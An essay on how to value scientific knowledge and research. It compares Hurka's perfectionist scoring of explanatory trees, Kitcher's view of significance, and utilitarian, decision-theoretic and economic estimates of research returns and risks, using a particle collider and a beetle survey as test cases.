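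Thomas Hurka (2024), of the University of Toronto, told an Oxford audience about an unsuccessful job interview at Harvard many years ago, where the question came up of whether it was intrinsically good to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island. He admitted that his answer could have been better. He gave a fuller one in *Perfectionism* (1993) and revised it in the Oxford lectures.

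Hurka gives even trivial knowledge, such as the number of grains of sand, a minimal value. He does not set a threshold below which truths have no value, because a large number of truths just below it would then be worth less than a single truth just above it. He says that going out to count the sand is still almost always a mistake, because the counter could be doing something better. He therefore needs an account of what makes some knowledge better than other knowledge.

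### Scoring a tree of explanations

Hurka ranks knowledge by its generality, which he measures in two ways. One is *intrinsic generality*, the extent to which a truth concerns many objects, times and places. Laws of motion that hold everywhere have far more of it than a fact about one lawn. He thinks each increase in extent must add less value than the last, and that the total must have an upper limit, because otherwise a single scientific law would be worth implausibly more than any particular fact. He also suggests giving some credit to facts that are merely remote, such as the chemical composition of a distant star, since knowing them takes the mind beyond the here and now.

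*Relative generality* depends on how many other truths a person has actually used a truth to explain. Hurka illustrates it with tree diagrams and a deliberately simple way of scoring them. Each truth a person knows gets one point, plus one more for every other truth that the person has used it to explain, whether directly or through a step in between. Newton's physics makes a convenient example:

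```
              Newton's laws of motion and gravity (7)
                 /                           \
      Orbits are ellipses (3)      Falling bodies accelerate
                                     at 9.8 m/s² (3)
         /         \                   /           \
     Path of     Return of         Fall of a     Range of a
     Mars (1)    Halley's          dropped       cannonball (1)
                 comet (1)         ball (1)
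```

The four facts at the bottom score one point each. Each of the two laws in the middle scores three, one for itself and two for the facts it explains. Newton's laws explain all six truths beneath them and score seven, which brings the total to 17. Someone who knew the same seven things but saw no connection between them would score only 7. If a single law explained six separate facts, with no middle row, the total would be 13.

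Hurka attaches no importance to the exact numbers, and they would be hard to defend. By the same rules, seven truths in a single chain, each explaining the next, score 28, although understanding a long chain isn't obviously better than understanding Newton's tree. The scoring also doesn't solve the problem of trivial knowledge, since measurements of eighteen separate grains of sand would score one point more than the whole tree.

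Hurka uses a further rule to stop trivial truths from adding up to great value. He sorts truths into kinds and gives little or no value to one more truth of a kind that a person already knows about, so knowing about ten thousand grains of sand is worth barely more than knowing about ten. He also gives a truth extra value when it explains varied things, as when Newton accounted for falling bodies and planets together. But he admits that the sorting reflects a judgement that knowing a greater variety of things is better, not a fact about nature. The scoring therefore rests on a judgement much like the one a sceptic questions when asking why knowledge of cosmology is worth more than knowledge of sand.

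This measure may not put fundamental physics on top. Physics has more intrinsic generality than geology because its laws hold everywhere, but knowledge of a small subject can have great relative generality, which Hurka thinks may matter more. He describes a pond north of Toronto that university biologists were studying. He supposes that they knew in detail how changes in the water's temperature affected one species after another, and so could explain a great deal about the pond. He says people can have valuable understanding of car engines, a friend's personality or the popular music of the 1960s for the same reason.

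A tree also keeps much of its value when the theory at the top is wrong. Newton's laws, since replaced by Einstein's theory, are strictly false, but an astronomer in 1800 had excellent reasons to believe them. Hurka suggests that a justified but false belief might have half the value of knowledge. The top of the astronomer's tree would then be worth 3.5 points instead of 7, and the rows beneath would keep their 10. The same reasoning would apply to the Standard Model, which particle physicists already suspect is incomplete.

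Hurka explains the value of generality partly by saying that grasping general truths exercises powers of reason that other animals lack. Von Kriegstein (2024) objects that perfectionism of this kind isn't sensitive enough to the difference between success and failure. Ptolemy, for example, reasoned about the planets with enormous skill but wrongly put the earth at the centre. Hurka can appeal to his other explanation, that knowledge matches the mind to the world and a false theory doesn't. But then the exercise of reason explains less of the value than it first seemed to.

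### What understanding adds

Ten of the 17 points in Newton's tree come from explanation, and Pritchard's account of understanding suggests why explanation might deserve them. Carter and Gordon's *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem* reports his view that people often credit knowledge with a special value that really belongs to understanding why something is so. In his view, understanding why has this value because it always involves a "strong cognitive achievement". An achievement is a success that comes from a person's own ability, as when an archer hits the target through skill rather than a lucky gust. It is strong if it takes considerable ability or overcomes a serious obstacle.

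People can often gain knowledge with much less effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jennifer Lackey's example of a visitor to Chicago who asks the first adult passer-by the way to the Sears Tower. The visitor comes to know the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Pritchard's example is a child who learns from a parent that faulty wiring burned their house down. The child knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because the child has no idea how wiring could start a fire. A newspaper reader who learns that the Higgs boson has something to do with mass is in much the same position.

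Schwartz objects that only the accompanying true beliefs have intellectual value. Suppose the child later learns about electrical resistance, heat and dry timber, and so gains several more true beliefs about how one thing led to another. If the improvement consists of those beliefs, calling it an achievement only describes how the child acquired them.

Hurka's scores can be made to fit this objection. The tree contains seven truths and ten explanatory connections, so we could reach a score of 17 by counting each connection, such as "Newton's laws explain why orbits are ellipses", as one more true belief. But then a belief about what explains what would be worth the same as a belief about sand. Hurka instead treats understanding as an especially valuable form of knowledge. He relies on Moore's idea of organic unities, and sees no reason why the value of a set of beliefs can't depend on the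 relations between them.

Scientists also seem to understand some things with the help of falsehoods. The encyclopedia describes Catherine Elgin's example of the ideal gas law. No actual gas obeys the law exactly, but it improved scientists' understanding of how real gases behave. Someone who thinks all the value lies in true beliefs could say that the law led to true beliefs about real gases. That may be right, but it treats the law as only a tool, and physicists don't usually describe their best theories that way.

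### Light on neighbouring fields

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wanted a ranking of scientific fields that governments could use. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963), he asked whether a field was ready for rapid progress and whether the people in it were competent. Members of the field can answer those questions, but Weinberg thought nobody should judge a field entirely by its own standards. He therefore also asked what it offered technology, society and the rest of science. He judged a field's scientific merit by how much it contributed to neighbouring fields and clarified them.

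Particle physics did badly on these outside criteria. Weinberg accepted that very able people were working on deep questions in the field, but he thought it was too remote from the rest of science to illuminate much of it, and he saw little practical use for the results. Molecular biology did far better. In the same year, an advisory panel recommended the large accelerator that Wilson would later defend before Congress. Weinberg said the expense would be easier to justify if East and West built a machine together, but that justification would have rested on international cooperation rather than on the value of the knowledge.

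Steven Weinberg, a physicist unrelated to Alvin Weinberg who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the Standard Model, ranked particle physics much higher. He argued in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992) that if we keep asking why, starting from almost any science, the explanations lead towards the laws of elementary particles. The two men could both be right about the facts, because Steven Weinberg was describing what those laws explain in principle, while Alvin Weinberg was interested in how much they help scientists in other fields. For example, the biologists at the pond would not change their work if physicists revised their figure for the Higgs boson's mass by one per cent.

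How well a field does on Alvin Weinberg's test can also change. Cosmologists now rely on particle physics to describe the first moments of the universe, which they could barely do in 1963.

### Significant to whom

Hurka and Alvin Weinberg both imply that a well-informed outsider could work out which knowledge matters more. The philosopher Philip Kitcher agrees that science should look for significant truths, but he came to doubt that there is a single standard of significance. According to the HPS Podcast, he first thought that explaining meant unifying, which is accounting for many facts with few patterns, and later accepted several kinds of explanation. *Science and the Common Good* (Longino, 2022) identifies his rejection of a single standard of significance as the main change from his earlier views.

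Kitcher changed his view in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He still believed that scientists discover truths about a world independent of us, but he denied that the world determines which truths are worth discovering. A review in *American Scientist* sums up the challenge as "Important to whom, and for what purpose?" Kitcher compares science to map-making. A map of the London Underground and a geological map of the city can both be accurate, and nobody can say which is better without knowing what the user wants to do.

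Kitcher illustrates his view with "significance graphs." Magnus (2008) explains in *Regarding scientific significance* that these show which questions are significant and how. They resemble Hurka's trees, except that a question gets its significance through links to other questions and, in the end, to something people want, which may be a practical benefit or just the satisfaction of curiosity. For example, physicists measure how often the Higgs boson decays into two photons because the answer may help explain where mass comes from. On Kitcher's view, that explanation matters because people are curious about it.

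The American Scientist review contrasts this with the physicist Richard Feynman's test, that a problem is important if its solution sheds light on other problems. This is close to Alvin Weinberg's test, and Kitcher can ask why the other problems are important. If they matter only because they shed light on still others, we never reach anything that matters for itself. Hurka can stop the regress by saying that understanding is good whether or not anybody wants it. Kitcher stops it by appealing to human interests, which is less mysterious, but people can be intensely interested in trivia. If a whole country became obsessed with film stars' birthdays, he would need some way to avoid calling research into those birthdays significant.

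### Adding up the merits

Suppose we set Kitcher's doubts aside and agree on a list of things that make knowledge better. We would still have to combine them. Bergström (1996), in *Scientific value*, explains how hard this is for scientific theories, using the historian Thomas Kuhn's list of five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. These can conflict, since one theory may be simpler and its rival more accurate. For an overall verdict, Bergström writes the value V of a theory T as a weighted sum:

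V(T) = W₁C₁(T) + W₂C₂(T) + … + WₖCₖ(T)

Each C is the theory's score on one criterion, and each W is that criterion's weight. The formula requires a complete list of criteria, a weight for each, and scales on which equal steps represent equal differences. Bergström thinks we may never have more than rough versions of these.

The ranking can depend on the weights. If one piece of knowledge scores 9 for extent and 2 for explanatory power, and another scores 3 and 6, the totals with equal weights are 11 and 9. If explanatory power counts double, they are 13 and 15.

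A wine blender works without a formula, and we trust the blender because we can taste the wine. Good scientists may be able to weigh the ultimate aims of science in the same way, but Bergström argues that we have no separate result to check, because we can't tell whether science has succeeded until we know how much each aim counts. Agreement among scientists doesn't settle the matter either. In experiments that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936, people in a completely dark room looked at a spot of light that appeared to move. Individuals saw very different movements, but their judgements soon converged when they described what they saw to one another. Similarly, European particle physicists' agreement about the Future Circular Collider doesn't show that there was a right answer to find.

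Averaging the weights that scientists use does not help either, because those weights vary between disciplines and periods, and it is unclear whose weights the average should include. Bergström concludes that for many pairs of theories there is no fact of the matter about which is better.

He reaches this conclusion by assuming that only the attitudes and behaviour of scientists could fix the weights. He is discussing how good theories are as science, and he thinks that knowledge has no intrinsic value. Hurka would reject the assumption, because he thinks some knowledge is better whatever scientists believe. But Hurka says he doesn't know how much weight intrinsic generality should have compared with relative generality, so he can't use his measure to settle close cases either.

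A theory that is better than its rival on every criterion is still better overall, however the criteria are weighted. Bergström also allows for progress over a long series of theories, since the last can be better than the first even if none is better than the one immediately before it. A funding committee can therefore be confident that knowledge about cosmology is worth more than knowledge about sand, but there may be no right answer when it chooses between a collider and a telescope.

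### Who has to know

The value of a discovery may also depend on who knows about it. In another of the Oxford lectures, Hurka quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who observed that many people consider fundamental advances in mathematics or astronomy worth substantial sacrifices, even if very few people ever understand them. They value "the mere existence of such understanding somewhere in the species". On this view, once one mathematician has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, humanity has proved it, and it doesn't matter much whether anyone does it again.

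This view suits the case for colliders very well, because it makes the number of people who learn the results almost irrelevant. Hurka gives it some weight, though he thinks perfectionists should care mainly about how well everybody lives. He adds that confirming that the Higgs boson exists was an achievement for humanity because it was so difficult, which is a separate good from knowing that it exists. He also mentions a national version of the view, in which each country has reason to want its own members to make discoveries, and this is closer to what Wilson told Congress.

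In practice, one person's knowledge is rarely enough, because researchers depend on one another. The two papers that announced the Higgs boson in 2012 each had roughly three thousand authors, and probably no single author could have explained every part of their experiment.

Bergström points out that as science advances, each person knows a smaller share of what there is to know. *Biological Abstracts*, an index of biology research, had 14,506 entries in 1927 and 21,531 in 1934. The historian Derek de Solla Price estimated in the early 1960s that science had been doubling every 10 to 15 years for at least two or three centuries. Most people can understand how a steam engine works, but only a small minority understand a laser. Bergström concludes that scientific progress has increased ignorance and that this is a bad effect.

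This conclusion doesn't follow from the shrinking share. When physicists discovered the Higgs boson, a few people learned about it and nobody else knew any less than before. But the shrinking share matters if knowledge is good because it improves the mind of the person who has it. A discovery that only five thousand specialists understand then adds very little, and teaching looks like a better investment. The €16.2 billion for the Future Circular Collider would pay about 15,000 science teachers €70,000 a year for fifteen years. Although they would discover nothing, they could explain the work of Newton and Darwin to millions of people.

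On Hurka's account, knowledge requires belief, so an unread paper offers only the chance of knowledge. Karl Popper, by contrast, argued that books contain objective knowledge whether or not people read them, and a defender of research might say that its results belong to everyone because anybody can look them up. Most papers have few readers, sometimes for good reason. Bergström used to ask professors from various disciplines whether about 75 per cent of the research in their own field was bad or uninteresting, and every one of them agreed.

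### The Higgs boson and the beetles

Two hypothetical projects cost the same. One would measure the Higgs boson's properties ten times more precisely than physicists can now. The other would find and describe 100,000 unknown species, many of them beetles. Biologists would not run out of species to find. They have named roughly two million, and Camilo Mora and colleagues estimated in 2011 that there are about 8.7 million, not counting bacteria and similar microbes.

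| What makes knowledge better | Which project does better |
|---|---|
| Number of truths | The survey, since every species brings many new facts |
| Extent in space and time | The measurement, since Higgs bosons are the same everywhere |
| Precision | The measurement |
| Variety | The survey |
| Explaining other truths | Either, depending on the results |
| Light on neighbouring fields | Probably the survey, because ecologists and medical researchers could use it |
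| Satisfying curiosity | Either, depending on whom we ask |

For Hurka, the value of each project depends largely on how much it would explain. If every measurement agreed with the Standard Model, physicists would have much the same tree of explanations as before, with more exact numbers in it. Hurka counts precision as a merit, so this would be worth something. A disagreement might eventually lead to a theory that explains the Standard Model itself, which could be worth far more. But Hurka is inclined to value a piece of knowledge only for what it helps someone understand at the time. On that view, a theory that nobody thinks of until 2070 adds nothing to the measurement's value in 2050, though the later understanding will be valuable when it comes.

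The survey could also be worth a lot or a little. Once biologists had described the first few hundred beetles, a bare list of more would do little better than the sand. But if they could use the survey to explain why tropical forests contain so many more species than northern ones, they would have a tree with a huge and varied bottom row.

Nagel's view gives a reason to do the survey first. The Higgs boson will presumably have the same mass in a thousand years, so physicists can measure it then. But if a beetle species dies out before anybody finds it, humanity will probably never know it existed.

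Defenders of the collider and defenders of the beetles can each choose a measure that favors their side. To justify the collider by its intrinsic value, a physicist would have to explain why extent and precision should count for more than variety, without assuming that physics is more important.

If Kitcher is right, philosophers and physicists can't settle on their own which knowledge is worth the most. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Science in a Democratic Society*, attributes to him the view that nobody is an expert on value judgements. Longino explains that in his ideal, which he calls well-ordered science, the public uses democratic deliberation to control the research agenda and the applications of science, but not its methods.

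In deliberation, unlike in an opinion poll, people who have never heard of the Higgs boson would first have to learn why physicists care about it, and those obsessed with film stars' birthdays would have to explain their interest to everybody else. Advocates would also have to give their real reasons. Kitcher notes that public defences of the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA, often emphasised medical benefits, while politicians and officials who favoured it talked more in private about its economic advantages.

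The collider might do well in such a discussion, since many people become curious about dark matter once someone explains it. But they might still prefer the beetles. A physicist could then correct their mistakes about the science, but couldn't tell them they had overlooked the more important truth, and would have to get them interested in the Higgs boson instead.

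## How utilitarians value research

Utilitarians would fund whichever of the Higgs boson and beetle projects does more good, so their choice depends on what they count as good.

Suppose physicists at the Future Circular Collider find out why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter, and nobody ever uses the answer. Utilitarians who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether this discovery was worth a great deal or almost nothing.

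### One discovery, three measures

Jeremy Bentham would ask how much pleasure the discovery gives. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he proposed judging a pleasure by criteria such as its intensity, its duration and the number of people who feel it. The antimatter discovery would delight several thousand physicists for years and interest many other people for an evening. If 100 million people each spent an enjoyable hour reading about it, and this were the only return on the collider's €16.2 billion construction cost, each hour would cost €162. An enjoyable hour at the cinema costs about €5. Bentham would have thought this comparison fair to physics, since he wrote that, prejudice apart, the game of push-pin is worth as much as music and poetry, and more if it gives more pleasure.

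The pleasure doesn't depend on whether the physicists are right. If they made a mistake that nobody ever noticed, people would enjoy reading the false explanation just as much, so Bentham would have to value it just as highly.

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that some pleasures are better in kind than others. One pleasure is higher than another if people who know both well would not give it up for any amount of the other. An hour spent understanding antimatter might then outweigh many hours at the cinema. But the people who know both of these pleasures well are mostly physicists, who are not neutral judges. Mill's test would probably also favour novels and string quartets, which cost much less than colliders.

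Most economists, and many later utilitarians, count satisfied preferences instead of pleasures. On this measure, a mistaken explanation that nobody notices is worth nothing to someone who wanted the true one, even though they think they have it. A real discovery benefits everyone who wanted to know the answer, in proportion to how much they wanted it.

It is less clear whether the discovery benefits people who wanted humanity to find the answer but never learn that it has. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a seriously ill stranger and wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never learns of it, and he finds it hard to believe that the recovery made his own life better. If he is right, a physicist who died in 1990 gains nothing when someone explains antimatter in 2055. Economists who measure existence value, however,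 count some preferences of this kind. Preferences can also conflict. If scientists typically want to make a discovery themselves, as Bergström thinks, each discovery satisfies one team and disappoints its rivals.

Hastings Rashdall would count the knowledge itself as a good, along with any pleasure it gave. The discovery would then have some value even if the physicists were too tired to enjoy it, and the unnoticed mistake would lack the value of knowledge. Rashdall ranked knowledge above pleasure and virtue above both. He also thought that we can weigh these different goods against one another, although Sidgwick had complained that nobody had a method for doing so. But Rashdall did not say how much of one good equals a given amount of another, so two of his followers could agree that the discovery was good in itself and disagree about whether it was worth €16.2 billion.

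### What an answer is worth to someone with a choice

Utilitarians more often defend research on the ground that people who know more make better choices. Decision theorists have a way of measuring this benefit. They start with expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, giving each outcome a weight equal to its probability. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning the answer, minus the expected utility of choosing now:

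Value of information = Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) − max EU(a)

Here *e* is a possible answer, P(*e*) is its probability, *a* is an available option, and "max" means that the agent chooses the best option.

Suppose astronomers have spotted an asteroid with a 5 per cent chance of hitting a city in twenty years. The government can launch a mission to deflect it, which would reduce welfare by 10 units, or do nothing and lose 100 units if it hits.

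| | It will hit (5%) | It will miss (95%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the mission | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 | −5 |

If the government has to choose now, it should do nothing and accept an expected loss of 5. A new telescope could show for certain whether the asteroid will hit. The government would then launch the mission only if it was needed, so its expected loss would be 5 per cent of 10, or 0.5. The information is worth the difference, 4.5 units, and the telescope is worth building if it costs less than that.

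Another telescope could show only whether the asteroid came from the inner or the outer part of the asteroid belt. Suppose that these are equally likely, and that the chance of a hit is 6 per cent if it came from the inner part and 4 per cent if it came from the outer. Doing nothing would then mean an expected loss of 6 or 4, both less than the 10 that the mission would cost. The government would therefore do nothing in either case, and its expected loss would average 5, as before. It would know the danger more accurately, but the information would be worth nothing to it because neither answer would change its choice.

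Information can be worthless in this way, but the statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free information can't lower the expected value of an ideally rational agent's choice. Whatever the answer turns out to be, the agent can still do what they would have done without it. The best option given each answer is therefore at least as good as the original choice, so the average over all the answers can't be lower. It is higher if there is any chance of an answer that makes another option better.

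Good's theorem applies to agents who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability and expect to keep doing so. It also requires that learning does not itself change the outcomes. A bank clerk, for example, may be safer not knowing the combination of the safe. The theorem covers only free information, so it does not justify expensive research.

By this measure, the explanation of antimatter is worth nothing as information, since nobody would use it to decide anything outside physics. It would help physicists choose their next experiment, but that help has value only if the experiment affects somebody's welfare or if knowledge is itself among the goods. The calculation leaves out choices and applications that nobody can foresee yet, and these may change the result.

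### Why companies leave it to governments

There may be nobody willing to pay for useful information. The economist Richard Nelson explained why in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). The results of basic research are often useful far from the field that produced them, so a company with a narrow range of products can use only a few of its own scientists' discoveries. It usually can't patent a law of nature and charge others for using it. The benefits may also take decades to arrive, if they arrive at all. A company acting in its shareholders' interests will therefore spend less on basic research than would be best for society.

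The economist Kenneth Arrow gave further reasons in 1962. Research is risky, and investors can't easily insure against its failure, because a fully insured scientist has less reason to succeed. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to buy it. Even if a company could charge for every use of a discovery, the result would be wasteful. Letting one more person use an idea costs almost nothing, so any price high enough to reward the inventor will turn away some people who could have benefited.

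Later studies of American research grants support Nelson's account. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) reviews several of them. Within 15 years, only about 7 per cent of medical research grants from the National Institutes of Health had led directly to a patent that acknowledged them, but about 33 per cent had a looser link to a patent through citations. Small firms with research grants from the Department of Energy captured between a quarter and a half of the value of their work, as measured by patents, and the rest went to others.

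Good Science Project's *Fundamental Research* calls basic science "the ultimate public good", because it brings no early profit and nobody can keep the rest of the world from using it. This is a good reason for governments to pay for some research that companies won't. But companies also won't pay for research that is worthless to everyone, so their unwillingness to build a collider doesn't show that a government should build one.

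### The average return

Economists have tried to estimate how much society gains from research as a whole, including the gains that nobody can charge for. The simplest method comes from Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*. They imagine that the United States stops all research and development (R&D) for a year and then carries on with the same projects a year late. The country saves a year's spending, but every later improvement in productivity also comes a year late, so people are always slightly poorer than they would have been. The ratio of benefits to costs is:

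ρ = (g / r) ÷ (x / y)

Income per person grows by 1.8 per cent a year (g). The discount rate (r), which converts later gains into today's terms, is set at 5 per cent. R&D takes up 2.7 per cent of national income (x / y). A permanent gain of 1.8 per cent is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36 per cent of a year's income. Dividing this by 2.7 per cent gives 13.3, so a dollar spent on R&D returns $13.30 on average.

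The calculation covers all American R&D, including the failures. Earlier economists often studied successes, such as hybrid corn, which returned about $7 per dollar. But the calculation also credits R&D with all productivity growth and assumes that the benefits come at once. If the benefits took 20 years to arrive, the return would fall to $4.90. If companies also had to buy new machines and buildings to use the new ideas, the return would be between $4 and $5.30. Counting longer lives and better products would raise the figure, because measures of national income largely miss them. Jones and Summers suggest $5 as a cautious estimate and think $10 or even $20 is plausible.

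The discount rate makes even more difference. At 1 per cent the basic calculation gives $66.70, and at 7 per cent it gives $9.50. Economists can't settle the right rate by measurement alone, because it partly depends on how much we should care about people who will live after us. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally, whenever they live, has reason to choose a low rate.

In a more recent study of government research, Fieldhouse and Mertens examined how American productivity changed after Congress altered research budgets unexpectedly and for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. They estimate a gross return of 140 to 210 per cent a year on non-defence research, before allowing for the declining value of old knowledge. They found no measurable gain in productivity from defence research within 15 years.

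The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the effects of its spending, is more cautious. In *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026) modelled an extra $30 billion a year for non-defence research from 2027 to 2036. They used two methods, one treating research as an investment like roads or machinery and the other estimating what the additional researchers would contribute. According to Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026), they found that each dollar would add $3.57 to national output over 30 years if the government borrowed the money, and $3.82 if it didn't. These are still good returns, but a dollar earning 140 per cent a year would return the same amount within a few years of the benefits starting.

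Neither figure includes what other countries gain. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) studies 69 foreign economies and estimates that the worldwide return to American non-defence research is about twice the return to the United States. An impartial utilitarian should use the worldwide return, though a finance minister may use the national one.

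The Association of American Universities, whose members do much of this research, cites a 2025 paper by Theresa Gullo and colleagues that found federal R&D pays substantially better than physical infrastructure. But there is little agreement about how much better. ITIF's *How Reducing Federal R&D Reduces GDP Growth* (2025) puts society's return on R&D at 30 to 100 per cent, and Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate is well above that range. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) says that different methods and data produce "wildly different estimates". The evidence that research pays well on average is strong, but a government can't rely on any particular figure.

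National output is also a poor measure of welfare, because an extra $100 matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one. Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, allowed for this by assuming that a 10 per cent rise in income does the same amount of good whoever receives it. A simplified version of the calculation runs as follows:

1. The world spends about $2 trillion a year on R&D, and productivity grows by 1 per cent.
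2. Another $20 billion would increase the spending by a hundredth, so productivity would grow by 1.01 per cent that year.
3. Eight billion people would then have incomes 0.01 per cent higher, for 50 years if we ignore anything later.
4. That does as much good as raising the incomes of 400 million people by 10 per cent for one year.

In the full calculation, Davidson gives R&D only 40 per cent of the credit for growth and allows for new ideas becoming harder to find, among other changes. The benefit falls to the equivalent of raising 180 million people's incomes by 10 per cent. Giving the $20 billion directly to people who live on $500 a year would raise the incomes of 400 million of them by the same proportion. Research can therefore do less good than handing out the money, even when its return in national output appears very high.

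### From the average to one more collider

Advocates of particular projects sometimes quote these averages as if they applied to every project. Suppose a country funds 100 projects at $1 million each. Ten return $133 million each and the other 90 return nothing. The average return is $13.30 per dollar, but someone who knew only the average couldn't tell whether a given project was one of the ten.

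Basic research makes up only about 17 per cent of American R&D, and particle physics is a small part of that. Companies spend most of the rest developing products. Jones and Summers say their method doesn't show which kinds of research are especially fruitful. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that it can't even show whether government research does better or worse than average.

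An extra dollar of research spending may also return less than earlier dollars, for example because the additional researchers duplicate existing work. Jones and Summers estimate that the extra dollar would return between $3.70 and $11.40, compared with the average of $13.30. That is still high, but the estimate is for a general increase in R&D, not for one machine.

The studies of government spending find very different returns to defence and non-defence research, which suggests that the kind of research matters a lot. Of the programmes they cover, Apollo is the most like a collider. Fieldhouse and Mertens describe a 2024 study by Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley of NASA's contracts with companies during the race to the Moon. Places with more of this work gained manufacturing output and jobs, but there was no evidence of lasting gains in local productivity. The study would have missed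 any benefits that spread across the whole country, as well as the research that NASA and the universities did themselves, so it doesn't show that Apollo's costs exceeded its benefits.

Jones and Summers give one argument for using the average anyway. Investors are bad at predicting which projects will succeed, and basic research is harder to predict than most things. If we can't tell which projects will do better, the average is the best guess for any of them, including a collider.

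This would be a good argument if we knew nothing about the collider except that it was research. But we know that it would study particles that last a tiny fraction of a second and can be produced only with enormous machines, which makes them hard to build into a product. Bergström listed fundamental particle physics and astronomy among the fields that had not been much use to humanity, and quoted a science writer who observed in 1969 that nobody could even imagine a use for knowledge of these particles. Physicists can reply that building accelerators has produced useful technology, but that is evidence about accelerators, and the average return on R&D adds very little to it. The argument from ignorance would also support spending the same money on a thousand small experiments, which would at least spread the risk.

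### Putting the harms on the same account

A utilitarian also has to subtract the harm research does. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this harm, because it concerns a single rational agent who receives the information and chooses what to do with it. Anyone can read published research, including people who want to build weapons.

The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett thought scientific research had done much more harm than good. In a 1981 article that Bergström quotes, he called it "indisputable, with hindsight" that we would be far better off if all scientific research had stopped for good in 1900 or 1920. He expected later research to do even more damage. He thought its benefits would go mainly to people in rich countries, if anyone used them at all, and that some discoveries would certainly lead to new horrors.

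Bergström thought Dummett was too certain but might well be right, and tried to weigh the benefits of research against its harms. He counted only the welfare of humans and other creatures that can feel.

| | In favour of science | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | Scientists enjoy solving problems, and everyone has television, cars and recorded music | Much research is tedious, and the inventions may only have replaced other pleasures |
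| Power over nature | People can do many things they couldn't do before | The benefits go mostly to a few, and experts disagree about how to run complex economies and technologies |
| Health | Some diseases have vanished, and people live longer | Pollution, new illnesses, poor quality of life for many old people, and the death of at least 100 million laboratory animals a year |
| Security | Better protection from illness, floods and storms | Deadlier weapons and radioactive waste |
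| Education | People are better at solving problems and have more choices | New inequalities, and better ways to manipulate people |

His most striking evidence is a count in which 92 wars between 1820 and 1859 killed 0.8 million people, while 117 wars between 1900 and 1949 killed 42.5 million. He concludes that past science has probably left us worse off than we would have been without it. He admits that this is a personal judgement and that no scientist could check it, since it requires comparing our history with one that never happened.

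The entry for health looks much too pessimistic now. Bergström wrote that about 40,000 children were dying every day. By 2023 the United Nations put the figure at about 13,000, although the world's population had grown by more than two billion. The gains haven't gone only to the rich, either. World life expectancy rose from 56 years in 1970 to nearly 73 in 2019, according to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023). Not all of this came from new research, but antibiotics and the polio vaccine did, and Dummett would have stopped science before anyone discovered them. The trend in war deaths hasn't continued either, since fewer people died in wars in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first.

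Bergström also argues that progress raises people's expectations faster than it can meet them, so better conditions don't necessarily make people happier. This may be true of cars and televisions, but rising expectations do little to offset the welfare of the several million children a year who would otherwise have died.

The best case for Dummett's view rests on disasters that haven't happened yet. A nuclear war could undo a century of gains in health, and a world that had given up research in 1920 would have no nuclear weapons. Assessing this argument requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, which nobody can do by adding up past deaths.

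Clancy makes this kind of estimate for biology. Research may soon allow small groups to design viruses far deadlier than natural ones. If science as a whole moves faster, that danger arrives sooner, but so do new medicines and higher incomes. To compare them, Clancy imagines a parent who can delay both by pausing science for a year. Let U be the value of one lifetime and d the extra risk of death in each year of danger. Without the pause, the child faces one more dangerous year. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so the expected loss is 2dU. The benefits of research arrive slowly, so in this example only the grandchild receives them. A year of science makes the grandchild's lifetime about 0.125 per cent better through higher income and 0.261 per cent better through longer life. The loss equals the gain when:

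2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d ≈ 0.19%

In more detailed versions of the model, the break-even risk is 0.13 to 0.15 per cent a year. For comparison, Covid-19 killed about 0.1 per cent of the world's population in 2021. So science would still be worth having unless every year it led to something worse than Covid-19 was in 2021.

Clancy took forecasts of the risk from a 2022 tournament with 170 participants. About half were specialists, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of about 0.002 per cent a year, and those of the 14 specialists in biological threats about 0.04 per cent. Both are well below the break-even level. If science carried no such risk, an average dollar spent on it would do 69 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The risk lowers this to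 68 times using the superforecasters' estimates and 48 times using the specialists'. The forecasts are four years old, and Clancy expects advances in artificial intelligence to make biological weapons easier to build.

The result can reverse if an engineered virus might end civilisation, because the loss would then include everyone who would have lived afterwards. The specialists' forecasts imply that faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than a threshold of between 95 and 472 years of the present world's welfare. The superforecasters' forecasts put that threshold between 19,000 and 91,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. But our species has existed for about 300,000 years, and a utilitarian who confidently expects it to last as long again, with at least as many people living at least as well as today, would have to oppose faster science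 on either set of forecasts. The exception is if researchers have already published everything a terrorist would need, because slowing science would then no longer delay the danger, and only the benefits of faster science would count.

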